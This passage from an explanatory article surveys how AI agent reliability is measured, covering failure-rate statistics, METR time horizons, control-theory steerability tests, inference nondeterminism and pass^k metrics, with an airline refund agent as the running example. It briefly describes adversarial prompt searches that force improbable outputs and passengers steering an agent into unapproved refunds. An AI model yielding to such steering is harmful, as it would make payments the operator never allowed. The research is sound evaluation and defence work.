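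The requests may not be independent either. After a snowstorm, hundreds of passengers ask about the same cancelled flights, and an agent that misreads one rule will get all of those requests wrong. Suppose 2,000 conversations come from 200 incidents, ten from each, and outcomes within an incident have a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction for clustered samples divides the sample size by $1 + (10-1) \times 0.5 = 5.5$, so the 2,000 conversations provide about as much information as 364 independent ones.

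Zhao works through an invented example of a support system that answers billing questions and cannot change accounts. Its operator will accept it only if the upper 95% confidence bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. Testing gives an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the system doesn't pass, even though the estimate is within the limit. The true rate might still be below 2.5%, but the operator hasn't shown that with the required confidence.

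Zhao presents all this as a research agenda, and nobody has yet validated it as a whole. Applying it to agents will take further work, because a tester has to define where a task ends and what state the tools are in when it begins, and has to check intermediate actions as well as the final message.

### Combining evidence from different kinds of task

An operator usually has plenty of data on common requests and very little on rare ones. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to use both. Its method, HIP-LLM, sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as data-science problems in Python. It assumes that results in one subdomain are evidence about the others in the same domain, but not about other domains.

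Let $\theta_{ij}$ be the chance of success on a task from subdomain $j$ of domain $i$. If the model gets $C_{ij}$ of $N_{ij}$ test tasks right, the method sets

$$C_{ij} \sim \text{Binomial}(N_{ij}, \theta_{ij}), \qquad \theta_{ij} \sim \text{Beta}\big(\mu_i\nu_i,\ (1-\mu_i)\nu_i\big)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the expected success rate in the domain, and $\nu_i$ expresses how closely the subdomains cluster around it, measured as an equivalent number of past observations. For given values of both, the expected success rate after testing is

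$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{ij}] = \frac{C_{ij} + \mu_i \nu_i}{N_{ij} + \nu_i}$$

A large sample dominates this formula, whereas a small one moves the estimate only slightly from $\mu_i$.

Suppose the airline checks 1,000 seat changes and finds one failure, then checks 20 refunds for trips with several legs and finds one there too. The raw failure rates are 0.1% and 5%. If the airline's engineers expect 98% success in general and give this belief the weight of 50 observations, the estimates become 0.19% for seat changes and 2.9% for the refunds. In the running example, the agent's true failure rate on these refunds is 5%, so pooling has made the riskiest requests look safer than they are. This happens because 20 refunds are too few to outweigh the engineers' optimistic expectation.

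Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues deal with this by using a range of prior beliefs. They give $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$ probability distributions whose parameters vary over intervals, then update these distributions with the test data. This produces a range of answers, one for each admissible prior. A simplified version for the airline lets the expected success rate vary from 95% to 99% and its weight from 30 to 100 observations. The estimated failure rate for refunds then ranges from 1.7% to 5%, which reflects how little 20 refunds can establish.

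The method then weights each subdomain by how often users need it. If $\Omega_{ij}$ is the share of subdomain $j$ within its domain and $W_i$ the share of the domain in all use, the overall success probability is

$$p_L = \sum_i W_i \sum_j \Omega_{ij}\theta_{ij} $$

The simplified calculation gives an overall failure rate between 0.24% and 0.77% for the quiet week's mix of requests, and between 0.92% and 2.8% for the mix after the snowstorm. The agent therefore clearly exceeds the one-in-200 (0.5%) limit in a disrupted week, but we can't tell from these data whether it meets the limit in an ordinary week.

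The paper's experiments used four public benchmarks and four models that are now old. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on another. Its combined success rate is about 87% if the harder test makes up 10% of use, and about 59% if it makes up 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same tests, so its rate barely depends on the mix. The mixes were invented for the experiment, but the comparison shows that a buyer who doesn't know the mix of requests can't rank two models by reliability.

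Using a range of priors doesn't correct a wrong profile. In a simulation with a known success rate of 0.586, the researchers based the profile on dataset sizes instead of the true pattern of use. With small samples, the method's central estimates ran from 0.571 to 0.575, so the whole range was too low. The method also assumes that each task begins in a fresh session and ends in plain success or failure, and it excludes agents whose earlier actions affect later tasks. The airline could use it for the first decision in each conversation, but not for a long conversation in which one wrong cancellation leads to others.

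### Whether a fitted curve can replace the test

Counting rare failures takes many trials, so one possible shortcut is to measure an agent on long, difficult tasks, where it fails often, and use a fitted curve to estimate how rarely it fails on short ones. Most of the data for this come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do the tasks that an agent completes in half of its attempts.

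METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve relating success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate. It measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent can run, since agents are usually several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, so the horizon doesn't directly measure how many refunds an agent can handle in a row.

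The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). It assumes a constant hazard rate, which means that the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, counted in human working time, is always the same. Success then declines like the radiation from a radioactive material, and the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is the half-life:

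$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$, and $T_p$ is the longest task the agent completes with probability $p$. This is what we would see if a long task were a chain of small steps and the agent never recovered from a mistake. The curve predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes against 59, a ratio of 0.25, which is within the margin of error.

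Gus Hamilton then refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change during a task:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}, \qquad T_p = T_{50}\left(\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k}$$

With a shape $k$ of 1 this is Ord's curve, and with $k$ below 1 the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading agents and 0.37 for humans. The choice of $k$ makes little difference to the 80% horizon and a great deal to the 99% one, as an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours shows:

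| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard ($k = 1$) | 3.2 hours | about 9 minutes |
| Weibull, $k = 0.9$ | 2.8 hours | about 5 minutes |
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds |

If a refund takes a trained employee five minutes, the constant-hazard curve predicts that this agent gets 0.6% of refunds wrong, and the Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$ predicts 3.8%. These predictions are too far apart for the airline to base a decision on them, but it could largely settle which is right by checking 300 real refunds. It would expect about two failures if the constant-hazard curve is right and 11 or 12 if the Weibull curve is right.

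Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, persuaded that $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout a task but much the same $k$. For a given 50% horizon, a $k$ below 1 means that agents do better on very long tasks than the constant-hazard hypothesis predicted, and worse on short ones. Most of an airline's tasks are short.

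The Weibull curve isn't clearly right either. METR's curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long, which in the example above would be about ten minutes instead of 31 seconds. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". With $k = 0.37$ and a ten-hour 50% horizon, the Weibull would also put a person's 99% horizon at 0.4 seconds, which is hard to take literally.

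A falling hazard rate also doesn't necessarily mean that agents become more reliable as they work. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If tasks of the same length differ this much, the agent tends to fail the hard ones early, and the runs that remain are mostly on easier tasks. The fitted hazard rate then falls even if the agent's risk on each task is constant. Ord raised the same possibility in 2025 about the human data, which mix people of different ability. The fitted $k$ therefore depends partly on which tasks METR chose, and an operator with other tasks can't assume that the same value applies.

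METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and time reliably. As a rough guide, the formula for test size requires 299 tasks at each length, all passed, for 95% confidence in a 99% success rate. Errors in the tasks would also affect the result heavily. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98% and have no 99% horizon.

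### Current horizons and experiments on task length

The 50% horizon has grown quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the curves above still applied, a 27-hour horizon would imply a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes with a constant hazard, or 84 seconds with a Weibull shape of 0.6.

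In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, because agents had become too capable for the existing ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents solved too much of it to be told apart. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. So even the middle of the curve, where failures are common, was uncertain by a large factor.

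Rapid growth in horizons may well solve the problem anyway, and operators should expect much better agents. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If every horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon does under a constant hazard, and about three years after with a Weibull shape of 0.6. But an operator deciding this month whether to let an agent pay refunds needs to know its present failure rate, which a forecast of the trend doesn't provide.

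The curves also treat length as the main thing that makes a task hard. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested this with 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They split the tasks in each field equally among four length ranges, from under five minutes of human work to over two hours. Ten open models attempted every task three times with each of two harnesses. Repeating the tasks also let the researchers calculate pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. The study covers 23,392 attempts.

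Each part of a task had a weight, so a partly completed task earned partial credit. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing it hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. A curve fitted to the software tasks would therefore have overestimated the score on short documents and predicted a decline on longer ones that didn't occur. The longer tasks weren't extended versions of the short ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. The same is true of METR's data.

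The models' ranking also changed with task length, and some that did well on medium tasks dropped several places on the longest. Khanal and colleagues also looked for what they call meltdowns, in which an agent stops making coherent progress and may, for example, start repeating the same tool calls. They detected meltdowns from a sudden rise in disorder among the last few calls. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, which the researchers attribute to those models' more ambitious plans. One of the two harnesses gave the agents a memory of earlier steps, which either lowered the long-task score or made no difference for each of the ten models.

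## What control theory says about steering a model

A failure rate measures how an agent behaves under its current instructions. The airline also needs to know what happens when it changes those instructions, for example by lowering the refund limit or asking for a more formal tone. Control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and cruise control, can show which behaviours an operator can bring about at all. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2023, and in 2026 an Apple-led group used it to develop a test that needs no access to a model's inner workings.

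### A conversation as a control system

Control engineers describe a system by its state, its inputs and its outputs. The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, an input is something the operator can change, and an output is something the operator measures. Feedback means using the output to choose the next input.

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, apply control theory to a conversation about booking a flight. A user asks for a flight to Boston on Tuesday, the model asks whether morning or afternoon is better, and the user asks for the morning and a window seat. The state is the whole exchange so far, the input is the user's next message, and the output is whichever feature of the reply the user cares about. The user supplies feedback by reading each reply before writing again, but can't see the computation that produced it, which makes control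 harder than it would be from inside the model. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, also survey methods that use other inputs, which edit the model's parameters or its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

Suppose the airline's agent also drafts letters of apology, and a program scores how formal each letter is on a scale from 0 to 1. The reachable set contains every score that some allowed sequence of inputs can bring about from one given starting point. For a starting point $x_0$, inputs $u_0, \dots, u_{t-1}$ and an output $y_t$ after $t$ turns, it is

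$$\mathcal{R}_t(x_0) = \{\, y : \text{some } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \text{ give } y_t = y \,\}$$

The controllable set contains only the scores that are reachable from every starting point:

$$\mathcal{C}_t = \bigcap_{x_0} \mathcal{R}_t(x_0)$$

If the agent can write a very formal letter after most openings, but never after a passenger has begun with a joke, very formal letters are outside the set of outputs it can produce after every opening. A single odd opening can leave this set empty, so researchers usually require only that the agent can produce an output after nearly all openings.

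Neither set shows whether the agent does what people ask. An agent that ignored the requested score and chose one at random could produce every score from every opening. Its controllable set would be complete, yet a request for 0.8 would be as likely to produce 0.3 as 0.8. Calibrated control also requires the output to follow the request. ("Calibrated" here does not refer to stated confidence.) Conversely, an agent might closely match every request between 0.3 and 0.7 but never produce a score outside that range.

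### Two papers from 2023

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) treats a model's state as the text in its context window, which is the recent text the model can process. Each new token is added to the window and, once the window is full, displaces the oldest. The paper argues that reachability alone means little for a model that samples at random, because almost any text has some tiny probability of being produced. It therefore calls a model controllable only if, for any meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model produce it almost certainly. "Meaningful" covers roughly anything that people could assemble from text on the internet.

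The paper proves two conditions for controlling the last few tokens of a conversation. Control is possible only if, whatever the most recent tokens are, some choice of earlier text can produce each possible next output. Control is guaranteed if changing one particular token, with all the others fixed, can produce each possible next output in exactly one way. To conclude that real chatbots are controllable, the paper adds a postulate that a well-trained model maps meanings to meanings one to one, at least with high probability. It calls this postulate "the most fragile element of our analysis" and says that the experiments needed to test it would be too large to be feasible. The paper's own experiments instead tested whether models could judge complete sentences, so it remains open whether any actual model is controllable.

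In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) dropped the restriction to meaningful text. They searched directly for prompts of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a short Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the most probable continuation. They turned off random sampling, so the models always output the most probable token. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which are now old.

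The search succeeded more than 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens that were initially most probable. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole ranking of tokens, the success rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46%. But adding four tokens or fewer could make some of the least probable tokens the most probable, so a low initial probability is poor evidence that a model won't produce something. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better search might have found a prompt that worked.

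Bhargava and colleagues also proved that some outputs are out of reach, though only for a single self-attention layer, the component through which tokens exchange information. Take the layer's output for the fixed passage alone, and let $Y_{\perp}$ be the part of it that doesn't point towards the desired output. Adding $k$ tokens can cancel only a limited amount of this part, so no prompt of that length works if, at any position in the passage,

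$$\lVert Y_{\perp} \rVert > k\gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights, the passage and the largest size allowed for the vectors that represent the added tokens. The limit grows in proportion to $k$, so fewer outputs are unreachable when the prompt is longer. A full model stacks many such layers with other operations between them, and the experiments controlled only one token. Steering a whole letter or a conversation was still an open problem.

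### How GenCtrl estimates the two sets

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies control theory to conversations. The ICLR machine-learning conference lists the paper as *A Formal Controllability Toolkit for Black-Box Generative Models*. The tester chooses a distribution of starting points, a distribution of inputs and a readout, which is a function that measures some property of each reply, such as its length in characters or its formality.

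The first algorithm estimates the reachable set from one starting point. It divides the measurement scale into $N$ bins, because a model that writes in discrete tokens can't hit every exact value on a continuous scale. It then runs $m$ conversations with randomly drawn inputs, records the measurement after $t$ turns, and keeps every value reached, plus a margin on either side. The first theorem gives the number of conversations that is enough to find, with confidence $1-\delta_R$, every bin that the inputs hit with probability at least $p$:

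$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\ln(\delta_R/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

The proof resembles the calculation of how many requests a reliability test needs. All $m$ conversations miss a given bin with probability at most $(1-p)^m$, so the chance of missing at least one of the $N$ bins is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Requiring this bound to be at most $\delta_R$ gives the formula.

The second algorithm draws $k$ starting points, runs the first algorithm from each, and keeps only the bins that appear in all $k$ estimates. It aims to find the bins reachable from at least a share $1-\alpha$ of starting points. According to the second theorem, the number of starting points needed and the resulting overall confidence are

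$$k \ge \frac{\ln(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}, \qquad \text{confidence} \ge (1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ limits how much the estimate may wrongly include, and $\delta_C$ is the allowed chance of exceeding that tolerance when all the reachable-set estimates are sound. A bin that too few starting points can reach will survive all $k$ draws with probability below $(1-\alpha)^k$, which shrinks quickly as $k$ grows. Both theorems need only independent samples and a measurement with a bounded range, and assume nothing about how the model works.

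### A case with ten levels of formality

Suppose the airline divides the formality scale into ten bins, each 0.1 wide. It sets $p = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, so it ignores scores that fewer than one conversation in 20 produces, and it accepts scores reachable from 90% of openings. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta_C$ both at 0.05, the second theorem requires

$$k \ge \frac{\ln 0.0025}{\ln 0.9} \approx 56.9$$

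or 57 openings. If the airline is content to be 95% sure of each reachable set, the first theorem requires 104 conversations from each opening. But all 57 estimates have to be sound at once, and $0.95^{57}$ is only about 0.05. The airline would have run almost 6,000 conversations for a guarantee with about 5% confidence.

| Certainty of each reachable set | Openings | Conversations from each | Total | Overall confidence |
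|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57 | 104 | 5,928 | about 5% |
| 99.9% | 57 | 180 | 10,260 | about 90% |
| 99.97% | 61 | 203 | 12,383 | 95% |

The last row needs a few more openings because a $\delta_C$ of 0.05 alone would use up the whole 5% allowance for error. Greater certainty about each set takes fairly few extra conversations, since $m$ grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta_R$. Doubling the number of conversations from each opening, from 104 to 208, cuts the chance of an unsound estimate from about one in 20 to about one in 4,300. GenCtrl's software automatically splits the allowance in the way that requires the fewest conversations.

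Cheng and colleagues checked the first theorem on one model, Gemma3-4B. They used 10,000 replies to approximate the true reachable set, then ran the algorithm 200 times at various sample sizes. With the recommended 104 conversations, the algorithm reached the promised confidence, and about 40 would have been enough.

A less obvious weakness of the second algorithm is that it can miss scores it should include. A score reachable from 95% of openings belongs in the airline's target set, but it has only about a 5% chance of being reachable from all 57 sampled openings. Cheng and colleagues write that their estimate has no false negatives, but this is true only for scores that every opening can reach. Their coverage figures may be too low for scores that most openings, but not all, can reach. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe keeping any bin that at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the sampled openings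 reach. This is closer to the definition, but the proof behind the figure of 57 doesn't apply to it.

### What the experiments found

In the main experiment, three small models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) had to write a story with a given level of formality. Each conversation began with an unrelated opening line from another model. When a story missed the target, the model received an automatic message with the requested score, the story's actual score, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Few users would give feedback this helpful.

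Without examples in the request, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, and all of them leaned towards formal text. Amo Alonso and Pavone report that Gemma3-4B's controllable set covered barely half the formality scale. When the request included five sample stories at different levels of formality, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Examples helped Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B more than feedback did, since one turn with examples covered more of the scale than five turns without them.

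In the transcripts, Qwen3-4B tended to take the sample whose formality was closest to the request and change a few words, which may explain why the examples helped so much. Asked for 25.65% formality, it turned the sample "Wow I'm so tired" into a complaint about the weather that scored 12.27%, and after one correction it reached 25.24%. But when asked for 96.31%, the same model produced 99.72%, and four corrections barely changed the score. More generally, models often overshot the target when corrected, instead of settling on it.

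Cheng and colleagues then tested Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on formality, without examples. (They give the number of turns as five in the text and one in a caption.) Larger models covered more of the scale, but beyond the middle sizes they matched the requested scores little better. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed by about 0.25 on average. Always writing at 0.5 would also miss by 0.25 on average, though it would reach only that one score, and choosing a score at random would miss by 0.33.

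Results on one task didn't predict results on another. With five examples, the controllable set for average word length covered 61% of the range for Gemma3-4B, 18% for SmolLM3-3B and 7% for Qwen3-4B, which sometimes produced stock sentences about cats and quick brown foxes. But Qwen3-4B was the only one of the three with perfect control over whether a number was odd or even. SmolLM3-3B was right most of the time on average at that task, but it counted as uncontrollable because it couldn't produce both kinds of number from enough openings. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task* overstates this result when it reports that the model "fails completely".

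The gap between being able to produce an output and producing it on request was clearest in image generators. FLUX-s and SDXL could produce images at every level of colour saturation, but the correlation between the requested and actual levels was below 0.1. By Cheng and colleagues' own definition, saturation is fully controllable in both models, though they call it "not controllable" in their main text when the models actually lack calibration. FLUX-s followed requests for a number of objects much better, with a correlation above 0.9, but it typically missed the number by about 3.5 when asked for between 0 and 20 objects.

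### How far the guarantees go

The study did not test the frontier models of its time, as The Decoder points out. Its largest language model had 14 billion parameters, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so we can infer little from the results about how well those models would follow the same requests. There is some evidence that larger models have a similar problem, though those models are also from an earlier generation. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) reports that models including GPT-4.1, when asked to rewrite text, often changed features nobody had mentioned. The best of four attempts by a model with 8 billion parameters typically came closer to the request than a single attempt by GPT-4.1, so good rewrites were possible but rare.

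The mathematics of GenCtrl applies to a model of any size, but each guarantee holds only for the chosen inputs, starting points and readout. If the airline tests with polite English openings, it gets no guarantee about angry ones or messages in Portuguese. If the formality scorer is faulty, the guarantee will be precise but about the wrong quantity. The theorems hold for any distribution the tester picks, but Cheng and colleagues say explicitly that a guarantee obtained with one doesn't transfer to another. Amo Alonso and Pavone suggest that regulators could use such certificates alongside benchmarks, but one of their reasons, that a certificate holds "independent of any particular prompt distribution", goes too far. A certificate would need to state which distributions the tester used, much as a failure rate needs a stated operational profile.

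"Unreachable" means that the sampled inputs produce the output less often than $p$. A person who searches for the right wording may still find it, as Bhargava and colleagues did with improbable tokens. Lowering $p$ catches rarer outputs but requires more conversations. Testing several features together also requires more. Three features with ten bins each make 1,000 combinations, and since their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, finding all of them requires a $p$ of at most 0.001. At 95% certainty, that takes about 9,900 conversations from each opening instead of 104. Fewer are needed when features vary together, because they produce fewer combinations. Cheng and colleagues recommend coarse divisions such as safe and unsafe.

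### When an output should stay out of reach

A larger reachable set isn't always an improvement. Soatto and colleagues noted that if prompts can steer a model to any meaningful state, they can also steer it to toxic ones. They had an adversary in mind, but a passenger who keeps rewording a refund request may also steer the model to a payment the airline never meant to allow.

Soatto and colleagues proposed a second controller, under the designer's command, that would turn the model away before it reached an undesired state and otherwise interfere as little as possible. They didn't expect anyone to be able to compute the best such controller for the chatbots of the time without further assumptions. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a simpler version that works inside the model. A sensor computes a reading $\zeta = W^\top h + b$ from a layer's activations $h$, where engineers have fitted $W$ and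 $b$ to labelled examples of a feature such as negative sentiment. If the reading rises above the permitted maximum $\zeta_{\max}$, the controller adds the smallest correction that brings it back:

$$u = (\zeta_{\max} - \zeta)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert^2}$$

The correction does nothing while the reading stays within bounds. On Llama-3-8B, a correction of this kind reduced negative sentiment and left the text about as natural as before. The method depends on finding the feature in the activations. Finding it is plausible for tone, but probably harder for whether a passenger is owed €480, which depends on the booking and the fare rules.

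Staff should be able to set any refund limit and have the agent follow it, but passengers should not be able to get an unapproved payment above that limit. A single coverage score would combine these two requirements, so the airline could run the first algorithm twice, once with staff settings as the inputs and once with passengers' messages. It would look for full coverage in the staff test and no coverage above the limit in the passenger test.

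The formality settings would be far too coarse for the passenger test. If 1% of conversations led to a payment above the limit, there would be a 35% chance of seeing none in 104 conversations. With two bins, within the limit and above it, a tester needs about 3,700 conversations from each opening to be 95% certain of finding any breach that occurs at least once in 1,000 conversations. Even that wouldn't meet the airline's requirement that the agent never exceeds the limit. A check in the refund tool that rejects unapproved payments above the limit would, if it works correctly, prevent them whatever the passenger writes.

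## What repeated runs of the same task show

Benchmarks usually report only an agent's accuracy, the share of tasks it completes. This average mixes differences between tasks with differences between attempts at the same task. Suppose one booking agent has a 90% chance of success on every kind of request, while another always succeeds on nine kinds in ten and always fails on the tenth. Both have an accuracy of 90% and, if all kinds of request are equally common, the same probability of failure on demand. The airline should still prefer the second agent, because it can send the tenth kind of request to staff, whereas any request might go wrong with the first agent.

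### Two ways to score repeated attempts

Researchers can tell the two agents apart by running each task several times. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability $\rho$, and for $k$ independent attempts,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-\rho)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = \rho^k$$

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Averaged over tasks, the first agent has a pass@10 of almost 100% and a pass^10 of 35%. The second agent scores 90% on both. pass@k suits a programmer who generates ten versions of a function and keeps one that passes the tests. An airline whose agent pays refunds can't discard the failed attempts, so pass^k is closer to what it needs.

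Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the standard estimates for a task with $c$ successes in $n$ runs:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^\wedge k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%. This second method overestimates pass^5 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fifth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

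The gap between the two scores can be large. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so on about 42% of the tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

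### Why identical requests end differently

Random sampling makes outputs differ between runs of the same task, but they also differ at temperature zero. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the variation at temperature zero to how servers group requests.

A language model adds long lists of numbers at every step. Computers round each partial sum to a fixed number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0 on a computer, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result was identical to the last bit, although many engineers had assumed that the order varied because parallel processors finish at unpredictable times.

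A server processes requests together in batches, and the software splits its sums differently for small and large batches. Batch size varies with how many other people are using the server, so a passenger's refund could depend on how busy the server was. Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After the lab rewrote the software to always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were the same.

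*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed of the random number generator removes the sampling randomness but not the rounding differences. Measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) show that at temperatures above zero, these differences matter mainly for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8. They hardly affect an agent's choice when one token has nearly all the probability, but they may affect it when the probability is split between "approve" and "refuse".

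Few live services use the fix, probably because it slows the server down. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required identical results forced the whole batch onto slower software, and the server's output fell by 56%.

Making a model's output deterministic would also improve reliability less than one might hope. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues combined temperature zero with batch-independent software on three smaller models and ran every task three times. The share of tasks solved in all three runs (pass^3) rose from 12.5% to 18% for one model and from 15% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22% to 17% for the third. None of the three gave fully repeatable results, presumably because the desktop still varied slightly between runs. When the researchers made purely cosmetic changes to the desktop, pass^3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 61% to 56%.

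Unclear instructions mattered more. In one test, the researchers rewrote each task to state exactly what counted as success. In another, they let the agent retry up to five times with feedback on what it had misunderstood. The table gives pass^3.

| Model | Original task | Clarified task | Retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 58% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 67% | 71% |
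| Kimi 2.5 | 36% | 38% | 63% |

These gains are probably close to the most that clarification could achieve, since the researchers based the clarifications on the grading program and the simulated user knew why each attempt had failed. A real passenger can explain what they want but can't tell the agent which fare rule it has misread. Still, the results suggest that some apparent unreliability comes from requests that can reasonably be read in several ways, and an agent can reduce it by asking a question first.

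### Twelve metrics from Princeton

pass^k shows whether an agent keeps succeeding under fixed conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues wanted a broader picture. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries treat reliability, and took from them four recurring concerns, which they turned into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
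|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Whether performance survives changed conditions | Tool faults, changed data formats and tool interfaces, reworded requests |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches success | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines them |
| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks rules | Compliance, severity of harm |

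Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. If an agent succeeds in a share $s$ of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$(2s-1)^2,$$

and its score on a benchmark is the average over the tasks.

An agent that approves the same refund in three out of five attempts scores 0.04 on that task. Four approvals would score 0.36, and five would score 1. Zero approvals would also score 1, because the formula measures whether the runs agree, regardless of whether the agent is right. With few runs, the metric also overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding on each task would score 0.2 on average after five runs, although its true value is 0.

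Two of the other consistency metrics compare the agent's steps across runs. One compares how often it uses each kind of action, and the other counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of actions into another. Another metric measures how consistently the agent uses resources. Its score is $e^{-\text{CV}}$, where CV is the standard deviation of cost, time or number of calls divided by its mean, averaged over the resources. If the cost of handling the same request typically varies by half its average, the score is 0.61.

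The robustness metrics are ratios of accuracy, for example

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on reworded requests}}{\text{accuracy on original requests}},\ 1\right)$$

For safety, a language model reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules, including rules whose breach did no harm. An agent that skips an identity check breaks a rule even if the caller really was the account holder. Each run with a violation gets the weight of its worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If $S_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of runs without a violation and $S_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 minus the average weight among runs with one, then

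$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score as the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score to measure predictability. They leave safety out because an average would hide the catastrophic damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes such damage the other 1%.

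### The experiment with 15 models

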